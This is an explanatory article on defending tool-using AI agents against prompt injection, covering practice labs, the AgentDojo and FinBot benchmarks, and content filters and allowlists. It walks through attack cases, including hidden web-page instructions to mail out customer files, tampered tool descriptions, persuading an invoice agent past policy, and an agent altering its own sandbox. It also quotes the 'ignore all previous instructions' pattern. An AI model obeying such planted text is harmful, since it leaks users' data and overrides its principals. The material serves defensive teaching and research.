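# Hands-on labs for defending AI agents against prompt injection: allowlists, content filters and tool-call constraints

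## Prompt injection in agents that use tools

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker writes text that the model will read and that makes it act for the attacker instead of its user. The term dates from 2022. Against a chatbot, a successful injection mostly produces a bad answer. Many models now run as agents. A program calls the model in a loop, and on each turn the model can call tools (functions that read files, search the web, send mail or make payments) and read their results. An injection into an agent can therefore lead to a payment or a leaked file. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, described prompt injection as still unsolved at a London trade conference.

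Engineers practise defending agents in labs, where they build an agent with invented data, plant an attack, add a check and run the attack again. Some checks are content filters, which inspect text and pass, alter or block it. Others are tool-call constraints, where code outside the model limits which calls may run and with which arguments. Many of these constraints are allowlists, which name what the agent may use and rule out everything else.

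### The agent loop

Consider a support agent with four tools. It can fetch a web page, read a file, query the customer database and send mail. A user asks it to summarise a web page, and the program around the model works through these steps:

1. The program sends the model the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a description of the four tools, and the user's request.
2. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the call names the page-fetching tool and gives the page's address.
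3. The program runs the function.
4. The program sends the model everything from step 1 again, with the tool call and the page's text added at the end.
5. The model outputs either another tool call, which takes the program back to step 3, or a final answer, which ends the loop.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same cycle and stresses that the model only outputs a request, which the application's code then carries out. Between steps 2 and 3, ordinary code can therefore inspect the call before running it. Code that checks every proposed call at this stage and can refuse it is an enforcement point, and the rules it applies are its policy.

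Developers cannot always check a tool call before it runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own servers, and the call has usually finished before the developer's program receives any notice of it. A developer who wants to check each fetch has to supply their own fetching tool.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text, and in step 4 the model receives one long sequence of them. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that tool descriptions go into the system message and that a tool's result normally goes back to the model as a string. OpenAI (2025) also published the exact layout for its gpt-oss models. In its worked example about the weather in San Francisco, the developer's instructions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's result follow one another in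 a single string. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a short header gives its role. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks the roles in this order, from highest priority to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

Under that ranking, a command inside a web page should never override the user, but the model learned the ranking in training, and no parser enforces it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much role labels affect the role a model assigns to text. The researchers wrapped identical web text in the labels of different roles and trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the text was the same under every label, the probes could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then put text written in the style of a user's message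 under the tool label. Across four models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that the text belonged to the user, and at most 20% that it belonged to the tool.

Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file while it summarised a web page, the attack worked 2% of the time when the probes scored the planted command as least user-like, and 70% of the time when they scored it as most user-like. Ye and colleagues probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. They also found that most of the models they attacked ignored a plain, familiar injection nearly every time. They explain that models have memorised common attacks but can't reliably tell whose text they are reading, so a new phrasing can succeed where an old one fails.

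### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection is an older attack that resembles prompt injection. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, such as a request for the record of a customer with a certain name. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database parses the command and fixes its structure before filling in the name. It then treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look up.

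In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection, as many security engineers do. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argued that a database handles commands and values differently, whereas for a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference to grammar. SQL's grammar lets a parser separate code from data, but natural language has no grammar that marks whether a command is to be obeyed or merely reported. A developer can put markers around a web page and tell the model that everything between them is data, but the markers and the explanation are more tokens in the same stream.

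David C accepts that marking data and training models to favour the right instructions both make attacks harder, but argues that neither guarantees protection. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, he argues, because an attacker can reword a command endlessly. The post proposes a different comparison, to the "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them. It describes a language model as "inherently confusable" and says the developer should assume that it will sometimes be fooled and limit what it can then do, using safeguards that do not themselves rely on a language model.

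Tool calls make it practical to limit what an agent can do, because they have structure that the prompt lacks. A call to send mail, for example, has separate fields for the recipient, subject and body. Ordinary code can check the recipient against a list, whatever text led the model to propose the call.

### Direct and indirect injection, and what the attacker controls

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, write the model's context as

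C = ⟨s, u, d⟩,

where s is the system prompt, u the user's message, and d the data: web pages, files, tool results and so on. The model should follow s and u and treat d as material to work on. In direct prompt injection the attacker's text sits in u, because the attacker is the user. Someone who types a message to a support agent that talks it into revealing another customer's record is attacking directly. In indirect prompt injection the text sits in some part of d, and the user is usually an innocent party. David C gives the case of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text with an order to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter's software reads it as an instruction.

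Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though the two overlap. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to obtain content the model learned to refuse, and it needs no application around the model. An injection overrides the instructions of a developer or a user, and the attacker's goal can be as mild as making a shop's assistant recommend a competitor.

Separating u from d can be hard in practice. Most defences trust the user's message, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that this trust is misplaced when someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into the chat.

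Indirect injection is the main worry for agents with tools, since their work is largely reading other people's text. Narisetty and colleagues set out a threat model that is standard in this research. The attacker writes the content of at least one source that the agent reads, knows how the system works, including its defences, and may revise an attack after watching it fail. The attacker does not control the model's weights or the enforcement point. The assets to protect are the agent's power to act and the private data it can reach.

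The last restriction is an assumption that holds only if the builder enforces it. According to Poireault, Fogel described attacks in which the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. If the agent can edit the file that holds its policy, an attacker who steers the agent also controls the enforcement point.

### A web page that asks for a customer file

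If the support agent's user asks for a summary of a web page, an attacker who wrote part of that page can include an instruction to mail a customer file to an outside address. The program fetches the page and adds its text to the stream. The model treats the planted instruction as a request and outputs a call to read the file, and the program adds the file's contents to the stream. The model then outputs a call to mail the customer data to the outside address. Finally, it writes the summary, and the user sees nothing unusual. Sending private data to someone not entitled to it in this way is called exfiltration. Popa (2026) uses almost the same case in *AI Security Lecture 4* to teach the subject at Berkeley.

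The planted text does not have to be visible to a person. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) built a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, most of them hidden from human readers. One instruction was to email configuration files to an outside address. Programs that extract text from a page usually ignore its styling, so they extract white text on a white background like any other text. Four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary page text.

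A check could interrupt the attack on the support agent at several points:

| Point in the loop | Possible check | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's first turn | Allowlist of tools | A summary needs only the page-fetching tool, so the program withholds the other three |
| Page text on its way to the model | Content filter | The filter looks for planted instructions and removes them or blocks the page |
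| Proposed call to read a file | Allowlist of arguments | The customer file lies outside the folders that the agent may read |
| Proposed call to send mail | Allowlist of recipients, or human approval | The outsider's address is not on the list, or a person sees it and refuses |
| Body of the outgoing mail | Content filter | The filter finds customer data and blocks the message |
| Network connection | Allowlist of destinations | An upload to the attacker's site fails, though mail through the company's own server may still pass |

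A further kind of rule relies on taint, a label that marks data from an untrusted source and travels with it.

The filter on the page has to recognise an attack, so unfamiliar wording may get past it, whereas the list of recipients does not depend on the wording. But tool-call constraints stop only attacks that need a forbidden call. Another of Saxton's six instructions was to tell the user that a £52 subscription was free. An agent that obeys it returns a false summary without making any suspicious call, so no rule about files or mail can catch it.

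### Measuring a defence

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. If an engineer runs the support agent on the hostile page 100 times and the customer file reaches the outsider in 30 runs, the rate is 30%. A run in which the agent reads the file but the enforcement point blocks the email does not count as a success, because the goal was to get the file out.

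Clean utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate and a clean utility of zero, so neither figure means much alone.

A false positive is a legitimate text or call that a check blocks. The page filter might flag a news article about prompt injection, or the recipient list might stop a message the user wanted to send to a new customer. Even a low rate of false positives matters when attacks are rare. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, about one in 100,000. At that rate, a filter that catches 90% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would catch 90 of the 100 attacks in ten million pages and raise about 100,000 false alarms. In the terms Popa teaches, its recall (the share of attacks it detects) is 90%, but its precision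 (the share of alerts that are correct) is below 0.1%. An agent that someone has deliberately targeted will meet hostile pages more often, which improves the precision, but the filter will still disrupt ordinary work by flagging 1% of clean pages.

### AgentDojo

Most of the later studies take these measurements in AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings in which an agent works with realistic but invented data. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The security cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same setting.

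| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| All | | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each case, the software plants the attacker's text somewhere the agent will look during the user's task, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts and the agent's output to see whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model for this check because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

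They call clean utility "benign utility" and also report utility under attack, which is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, had a benign utility of 69%, a utility under attack of 50% and an attack success rate of 48%. Command R+, a weaker model, had an attack success rate of only 1%, but it completed just 25% of ordinary tasks. The authors suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injected instructions, so a low attack success rate can reflect a lack of ability.

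They also attached a detector to GPT-4o that scanned every tool result and aborted the run at any sign of injection. Attack success dropped to 8%, and utility under attack fell to 21%. Part of the loss in utility is deliberate, since the detector abandons the user's task whenever it catches a real attack. But it also raised too many false positives and cut utility when there was no attack.

Those scores describe models from 2024, but the environment is still widely used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models from six providers on it, and *StepGuard* (2026) uses it to test a guard model that checks tool calls before they run. By mid-2026 the environment offered over 900 pairs of tasks and attacks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

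A good AgentDojo score needs careful interpretation. The benchmark's designers meant others to add new attacks, but many studies run only static ones, which are fixed in advance, and leave out adaptive ones, which the attacker revises in response to the defended agent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, also object that existing benchmarks concentrate on tasks that the user's request spells out in full. Real agents often have to follow directions they find while working, such as build instructions in a configuration file. A defence that ignores all directions in the data looks safe and useful on fully specified tasks but fails on tasks that depend on those directions.

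## How a practice lab is built

A complete practice lab for defending agents has six parts: a deliberately weak agent, fake secrets and harmless stand-ins for its tools, a place to plant hostile text, a detector that decides whether an attack worked, a defence to add, and a rerun of the attacks. Not every lab has all six, but *Red-Team Your Own LLM API*, a four-to-five-hour lab in the course Tools in Data Science, does.

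### What each part is for

Students on that course spend the first 45 minutes building a deliberately vulnerable web service around a language model. They put a fake secret in the system prompt, give the model tools to send mail and delete records, add a function that fetches any web page and passes its text to the model, and leave out every check on the output. Hosting their own target keeps the exercise lawful, because they aren't probing someone else's product without permission. The undefended service also gives them a baseline. Ye and colleagues found that models often ignore familiar injections without any added defence, so a failed attack tells students about a filter only if the same attack worked before they added it.

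The tools are stubs, functions that print what they would have done and do nothing else. A stub for deleting records leaves the data alone but shows that the model called it and with which arguments. With real tools, a successful attack could do real damage. The fake secret is a string that occurs nowhere else, so if it turns up in an answer, the model has leaked it.

A lab needs a page, document or mailbox that students can poison, because if hostile text can reach the agent only through the chat window, the lab can teach only direct injection. Students host a web page with hidden instructions and have the service summarise it. They write at least 12 attacks, at least three of which must arrive through such a page.

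A detector decides by rule whether an attack succeeded, because people can easily misjudge this from the model's reply. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect an imaginary bank account with instructions to a language model and try to talk their way into one another's accounts. The game counts an attack as successful only if the model's whole reply is "access granted". A research assistant who did not know the purpose of the study read 104 replies that the game had scored as failures because they began with those words but then continued. The assistant thought that 69% granted access and another 29% partly did. An agent's reply is even less reliable, because a model can write that it has deleted a record without calling the tool, or call the tool and never mention it.

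Detectors also make mistakes. The sample test in *Red-Team Your Own LLM API* sends each attack to the service and fails if the fake key or the words "system prompt" appear in the answer. It would therefore fail a model that says it can't reveal its system prompt, and pass a service that crashed and returned an error page. The lab's first defence is to remove the key from the prompt, so searching for the key afterwards can only confirm that nobody has put it back. The lab has no tests of ordinary requests, which would expose both a crash and a defence that blocks everything.

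Students spend the next 90 minutes adding defences in a set order:

1. They remove secrets from the system prompt.
2. They put the tools on an allowlist and require human approval for destructive ones.
3. They check every tool call against a schema, a description of the fields and types that the call may contain.
4. They mark retrieved text as untrusted.
5. They clean the output before displaying it and restrict the outside domains it can reach.
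6. They cap the number of tokens and the money that a request can use.

Limits on what the agent can access and do come before trying to make the model distinguish instructions from data. This order fits David C's advice to assume that some prompt injections will succeed.

Finally, students run every attack again and write down which layer stopped it. Without that record, one strict layer could hide the fact that several others do nothing. They then turn each successful attack into an automated test that runs whenever the code changes, so that a later edit can't make the attack work again unnoticed. A quarter of the marks depend on showing, with evidence, which layer stopped which attack. Another 15% are for an honest account of what still gets through, and under the instructions, claiming to have solved prompt injection counts as a wrong answer.

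Another lab, *Prompt Injection Defense & Agent Security*, shows how easily a defence can fail unnoticed. In this 40-minute exercise for programmers, students build a filter that searches for phrases typical of attacks. They test it on a sentence that orders the model to ignore all previous instructions. The filter misses the sentence because its first pattern allows only one word between "ignore" and "instructions", and the sentence has two. Another pattern can never match because it looks for a marker in capital letters after the program has converted the text to lower case. The program prints the filter's verdict, but the lab supplies no expected result to compare it with, and students never run the attacks from the start of the lab against the finished agent.

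The weak agents in that lab have no tools, either. Students plant an instruction in an email telling the agent to credit an account, but the agent can only write a summary. No money can move, so a detector has no harmful outcome to find.

### FinBot and its five attack labs

FinBot is a larger practice system that OWASP provides online. The OWASP GenAI Security Project presented it in *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) as a way for builders and defenders to understand the risks of agents. It simulates the software that a financial company uses to deal with its vendors. An orchestrator agent hands tasks to five other agents, which register vendors, process invoices, check for fraud, make payments and send messages. Vendors and administrators also have chat assistants. The agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The tools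 sit on five servers, one each for files, payments, mail, system maintenance and tax.

*OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026) describes a three-hour workshop on this system for the SANS AI Cybersecurity Summit in April 2026. Participants need only a browser, and all the data is synthetic. The workshop is a capture-the-flag contest in which detectors automatically award points for outcomes, such as the agent approving an invoice it should have held back. FinBot does not use flags, the secret strings that competitors in such contests usually find to prove a break-in.

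| Attacker's goal | Minutes | Missing check | Outcome that scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the invoice agent's confidential rules | 15 | Nothing separates or inspects a vendor's text before it joins the agent's instructions | The agent's summary of its task discloses the rules |
| Get an invoice approved against policy | 20 | The policy exists only in the prompt | An invoice above $10,000 from a low-trust vendor has the status "approved" |
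| Delete another vendor's file | 15 | Only the web page enforces ownership of files | The deleted file belonged to a vendor other than the one in the session |
| Send vendors' financial data outside | 25 | Nothing verifies tool descriptions, and the agent has more tools than its role needs | A tool description has changed, and private data appears in an email or network request |
| Run a harmful script on the server | 20 | The vendors' chat assistant has a script tool that it never needed | The assistant runs a script containing a dangerous pattern |

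In the lab on confidential rules, the program copies the description on a vendor's invoice into the invoice agent's prompt, next to the thresholds for approving or rejecting payments. A leak can take many forms, so searching for a single string won't find it. FinBot instead has a language model score the agent's summary from 0 to 100 and counts the attack as successful at 80 or above. AgentDojo's designers avoided model judges because an injection might fool the judge too. A fake secret among the rules would allow an exact search, but that search would miss an answer that paraphrased the rules without including the secret.

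In the approval lab, the policy exists only as a paragraph in the prompt. Under this policy, a person should review large invoices from vendors with low trust. But the invoice agent can approve a payment without any check in code, so a persuasive story about urgency may change its decision. Oakley and Modalavalasa give full points for persuasion and half points for a crude order to ignore the rules. This also makes the exercise harder for content filters, because a plausible business reason contains no phrase that marks it as an attack.

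The detector for this lab checks the vendor's trust level, the amount and the invoice's status. Code at the enforcement point could check the trust level and amount before an approval and send the invoice to a person. Similarly, the detector in the file-deletion lab compares the deleted file's owner with the vendor in the session, and the file server could make the same comparison before deleting anything. In both labs, whoever wrote the detector had already worked out the missing rule.

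FinBot's web page shows vendors only their own files. The chat assistant bypasses that page and calls the file server directly, and the server does not check whether the vendor in the conversation owns the file. This is another example of the confused deputy problem. Filtering the vendor's messages would help little, because a request to delete a file is ordinary unless the file belongs to someone else.

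In the exfiltration lab, the attacker changes a tool's description without talking to the agent. Agents load these descriptions when they run, and the model reads them as instructions for using the tool. In OpenAI's arrangement, they have the same authority as the system message. Oakley and Modalavalasa recommend checking the integrity of descriptions, which a program could do by comparing each one with an approved copy. They also blame the number of tools the agent has. It can look up bank details, send mail and make arbitrary network requests, and the attack needs that combination.

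The script lab has the simplest fix, which is to remove the tool that runs scripts. A chat assistant for vendors has no business reason to run scripts on the server, yet it can use the system-maintenance tools. The model refuses obviously dangerous requests, but Oakley and Modalavalasa warn that its refusals depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Removing the tool works however the model responds. In four of the five labs, the missing check is on what the application lets the agent do, and ordinary code could supply it.

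### Time for attack and time for defence

The workshop's five attack labs take 95 minutes, and its defence lab takes 25. In the defence lab, participants connect a ready-made checker that inspects invoice approvals but only records its verdict, so the approval goes through anyway. The workshop never has participants repair the file server, remove the script tool or rerun the five attacks. Eleven of the guide's twelve optional challenges are also attacks.

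A participant can finish the workshop having exploited five missing checks without having added one that stops a call. Writing a check that blocks an attack but allows ordinary deletions is harder than recognising that a file server should check ownership. There are reasons to focus on attacks, though. An engineer has to find a missing check before adding it, each attack lab opens with a note on why the attack is possible, and three hours is short for people who have never seen the system.

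Students of *Red-Team Your Own LLM API* get 90 minutes to attack, 90 to defend, and then 45 to write the automated tests. The extra time lets them find out that a repair has failed and try again.

### University courses

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course at Portland State University that pairs a vulnerable agent with a repaired one. Students start with an agent that turns plain English into database commands and can run any command, so a user can have it delete the table of users. The repaired agent has a single tool, which takes a username, rejects it if it contains anything except letters and digits, and runs one fixed query to fetch that user's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). These limits block both direct requests to delete the table and SQL injection, however the model behaves.

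The repaired tool still does not check who is making a request, so any user can fetch anyone's password hash. Closing this gap would make a good further exercise. The same lack of authorisation lets a FinBot vendor delete someone else's file. The tool also pastes the username into the SQL command, so its only protection against SQL injection is the rule about letters and digits. A parameterised query would be safer.

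In another exercise on the course, the hostile text comes from a document. The agent has one tool that searches documents and another that runs commands on a Linux machine. It writes its tool calls as lines of plain text in a fixed format, and a planted line in one document imitates that format. In Feng and Baker-Robinson's example, a user asks about a Pokémon and the agent runs a command that downloads the university's home page. They trace the failure to the agent's code, which does not clean the search results, and to the command tool, which does not validate its input. They compare it to an attack on web pages in which hostile data enters a program at one point, the source, and does its damage at another, the sink. A check at the sink still works when hostile text has got past the source.

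George Washington University's summer institute for teachers covers how to design labs. In AI in Cybersecurity Education's *AI Application Security Lab Design Studio* (2026), participants first attack a weak study assistant that answers questions from a small collection of documents, some more trustworthy than others. The collection contains obviously fake markers that reveal leaks. The assistant's protective instructions are in its prompts, and the organisers point out that how well they work depends on the model. A lab result therefore applies only to the model tested, and an engineer who upgrades the model needs to run the attacks again.

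Small groups of teachers then sketch a shorter lab for their own classes. Each group must state what data the lab will use, what students will hand in, how to evaluate that work, and the lab's limitations. The marking scheme for the original lab again gives more weight to attack than to defence. It allots 60 of 100 points to the three types of attack, 25 to explaining the causes and reasoning about defences, and 15 to documentation, honest evidence and disclosure of help from AI. It has no separate points for a defence that works.

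Reddy's *Words As Weapons*, from the same university, presents a tutorial with three scenarios: an injection that alters a database, an indirect injection that steals sensitive data, and the theft of an image-generating model. Participants reproduce each attack and then implement a mitigation specific to it.

MIT's systems-security course, 6.566, covers agents in a guest lecture, which Anish Athalye gave on 30 April 2026. Students prepared by reading about CaMeL, a defence that restricts tool calls according to where their data came from. None of the course's five graded labs is about agents, but one teaches privilege separation, which means dividing a program so that each part has only the permissions it needs. In FinBot, applying that principle would mean giving the vendors' assistant no access to the script tool.

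### Evidence on learning

There is little published evidence that labs like these make engineers better at defending agents. Classroom studies tend to measure awareness, quiz marks or confidence. In *Thinking Before Prompting*, Nizamani, Chandrashekar and Ramakrishnan (2026) surveyed students before and after a computing course that included material on the risks of language models. In the second survey, students recognised more security problems, and prompt injection appeared as a new theme in their answers. This gain in awareness doesn't show whether the students could protect an agent.

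*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) draws on detailed records from capture-the-flag contests in which teams used language models to solve hacking challenges. Teams had to submit their conversations with the model or a log of the agent's actions, and the organisers gave no score for a correct answer that they could not trace through the log. Defence labs could use the same rule, since a failed attack proves little unless a log shows which check stopped it. However, the study compares ways of solving challenges with AI and does not measure how well anyone defends an agent.

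The best measurements come from the Tensor Trust game. Much like a lab, it shows players the full text of every attack on their account, the model's reply and whether the attack worked. Chen and colleagues analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024, including 12,531 breaches where they could follow the account for a week. The owner returned within that week after only 27% of the breaches. In 78% of those cases the owner changed the defence, usually by rewriting the instructions.

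To see whether the changes helped, Chen and colleagues grouped near-copies of each attack into a family. They then compared how often a family succeeded against the player before and after the change, and how often it succeeded against other players over the same periods:

Effect = (player after − player before) − (others after − others before).

In 218 breaches with attacks from the same family before and after the change, the attack success rate fell from 54% to 24% against the player and from 30% to 28% against other players. The drop was therefore 28 percentage points larger for the player. A weighted estimate of this difference, from the 203 breaches that allowed the full comparison, is 24.5 points, with a 95% interval from 13.3 to 36.2.

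The improvement was largest for the attack that players had seen. The relative drop was 47.4 points when the researchers counted only the exact text that had broken the defence, and 16.5 points when they used a looser definition of a family that included less similar texts. The comparison is rough because the estimates are based on different breaches, but it suggests that players often fixed the defence against the attack they had seen and not against similar ones.

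Many repairs did not stop the original attack. Across all the breaches that led to a change in the defence, the exact attack text succeeded in 86% of later attempts before the change and 36% after it. Returning owners tested the attack, or a near-copy, on their own defence within a week in only 42% of cases. A lab that requires rerunning the attack before it accepts a repair would expose such failures immediately.

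These results apply only partly to agents. Tensor Trust is a game, its models date from 2023, and its players defend accounts mainly by wording a prompt, with no tool calls to constrain. Players also chose whether to come back and change their defenses, so those who did may have been more capable defenders.

Players used the same records to learn how to attack. Within a week, they had used against other players 10% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks in circulation that had never reached them. Nearly all of this reuse came from players who were already attacking others, so the records seem to have turned few people into attackers. Chen and colleagues suggest testing a display that explains the technique but withholds the attack's full text until the owner has changed the defence. An organisation that logs successful lab attacks has to make a similar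 decision about who may read the log, which matters more if its live agents share the practice agent's weaknesses.

Chen and colleagues also propose experiments that randomise what people see after an attack, and standard tests that run every revised defence against the same set of attacks. In a similar trial of agent labs, researchers could assign some engineers to a lab and others to reading for the same number of hours, then have everyone defend the same agent. They could measure the attack success rate using attacks that neither group had seen, and clean utility using ordinary tasks.

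## Content filters on what the agent reads and sends

A content filter can check what an agent reads (user messages, web pages and tool results) for planted instructions, or what it sends (emails, web requests and answers) for private data. Filters for incoming text range from hand-written pattern rules to small trained classifiers to language models that find suspect text and remove it.

### Pattern rules

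A pattern rule compares text with a description of forbidden wording, usually written as a regular expression, a notation that describes a whole set of strings. Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, used 30 regular expressions to protect a programming tutor that must not give students complete solutions. One matches any text in which "ignore", "previous" and "instructions" occur in that order, whatever comes between them. It would catch the sentence that got past the 40-minute lab's filter, which allowed only one word in the gap. It would also flag a harmless email that asks the reader to ignore a previous message because the instructions have changed.

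Rules can look for more than phrases. LLM Guard, a library of language model filters from the security company Protect AI, includes a check for invisible Unicode characters, which a person can't see on the page but which still reach the model.

A pattern rule either matches the text or doesn't. It produces no score, so the only way to adjust the rule is to rewrite it. Blocking the whole text after a match is safer than deleting the matching words, because the rest of the attacker's instruction may still work without them.

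Maiorano tested the rules on 369 attempts to get around the tutor's limits and 111 ordinary questions, all synthetic. The rules stopped 112 attempts (30%), blocked none of the ordinary questions and took 0.03 milliseconds per query. With further checks added, 25% of the English attacks and 73.5% of the Brazilian Portuguese attacks still got through. About a third of the Portuguese attack patterns had no corresponding rule, and some attacks passed because a word had an extra accent.

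### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples of hostile and harmless text, so nobody has to write out the patterns. Llama Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Protect AI's model all build on DeBERTa, a family of small Microsoft language models suited to labelling text. The program splits the text into tokens and feeds them to the classifier, which outputs one number for "harmless", z₀, and one for "hostile", z₁. A standard formula turns these into a score between 0 and 1:

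p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)).

Ordinary code then flags the text if p is above a threshold. Meta's sample code picks whichever label has the larger number, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* also uses 0.5 in its example, and its function returns the text, a verdict and a risk score.

The default threshold of 0.5 can miss attacks that a lower threshold would catch without blocking more ordinary questions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 0.5 for Prompt Guard 2 in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* because the scores typically fall below 0.2 or above 0.8. On the tutor's queries, however, Maiorano found that lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 reduced missed attacks from 56% to 41%, and neither setting blocked any ordinary questions. At 0.01, Prompt Guard 2 missed 36% of attacks but blocked four of the 111 ordinary questions.

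Scales also differ between products. Cloudflare scores prompts from 1 to 99, with lower scores more dangerous, and a score under 20 means the prompt strongly resembles a known injection. Prompt Guard's scores instead rise with suspicion, to a maximum of 1, so code written for it would let through the prompts that Cloudflare rates most dangerous.

The classifier outputs only a score, so the developer has to decide what happens to flagged text. The program can abort the run, as the AgentDojo detector did, or withhold the flagged page and let the agent continue with its other sources. It can also ask a person, or only log the event.

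**Llama Prompt Guard 2** comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* defines a text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it would do any harm. The previous version had a separate label for embedded instructions that a model might follow by accident, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". The classifier is therefore not meant to detect a sentence on a web page that politely asks an agent to email a customer file somewhere, because that sentence doesn't try to override anything.

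On a private set of direct jailbreaks in English, the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The old version caught 21.2%. Meta attributes the improvement to a training penalty on overconfident scores for harmless text. The larger model takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor. The smaller model takes 19 milliseconds and caught 88.7% of attacks.

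The classifier can read only 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, at once. Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. Scanning more segments produces more false alarms. If each segment of a clean document has a 1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a 20-segment document has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of being flagged at least once.

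**Protect AI's model** classifies English text as "benign" or "injection". Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* warns that the model does not detect jailbreaks or handle other languages. The sample code on the card cuts the input off at 512 tokens, so the model never scans the rest. If a developer copies this code to check web pages, an attacker can evade the filter by placing the instruction after the first 512 tokens.

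**PIGuard** is the work of Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, the name it had at first. They trained it on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections, including injections written into 17 formats such as emails, spreadsheets and log files. Then they looked for words that the classifier had wrongly learned to treat as hostile:

1. They fed every token in the classifier's vocabulary to it, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any that it flagged showed a bias.
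2. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of those tokens.
3. They added these texts to the training data and trained the classifier again from scratch.

Li and Liu built NotInject to measure how often content filters mistake harmless text for an attack. Each of its 339 texts is harmless but contains one to three words common in attacks, such as "ignore".

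| Filter | NotInject texts passed | Other harmless texts passed | Attacks caught | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| Protect AI's model | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 15 ms |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |

PIGuard performs almost as well as GPT-4o in a five-hundredth of the time. It still wrongly flags about one in seven ordinary texts, which would make it hard to use in an agent that reads text continuously.

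### Surface features

NotInject shows that a classifier can react to a word instead of a meaning. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, explain how training produces this. Let z be the label on a training text and φ(x) some surface feature of it, such as whether it contains "override". If I(·;·) measures how much one thing tells you about another, the trouble arises when

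I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent of x; z).

In that case the classifier can label nearly every training example correctly by checking for the feature, and nothing in its training pushes it to detect the writer's intent. This can easily happen because attack collections are full of the same few phrases.

Li and colleagues tested five filters on 113 harmless texts with three trigger words each, and then on the same texts without those words. Protect AI's model flagged 54% of the texts with the words and 24% without. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 11.5% with the words and 1.7% without. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, flagged 58.5% with the words and still flagged 47.7% without, so most of its false alarms on these texts had some other cause. These effects are smaller than the paper's headline result, that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. For the filters, that figure compares texts containing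 three trigger words with a different set of harmless texts, so removing the words from the same texts is the cleaner test.

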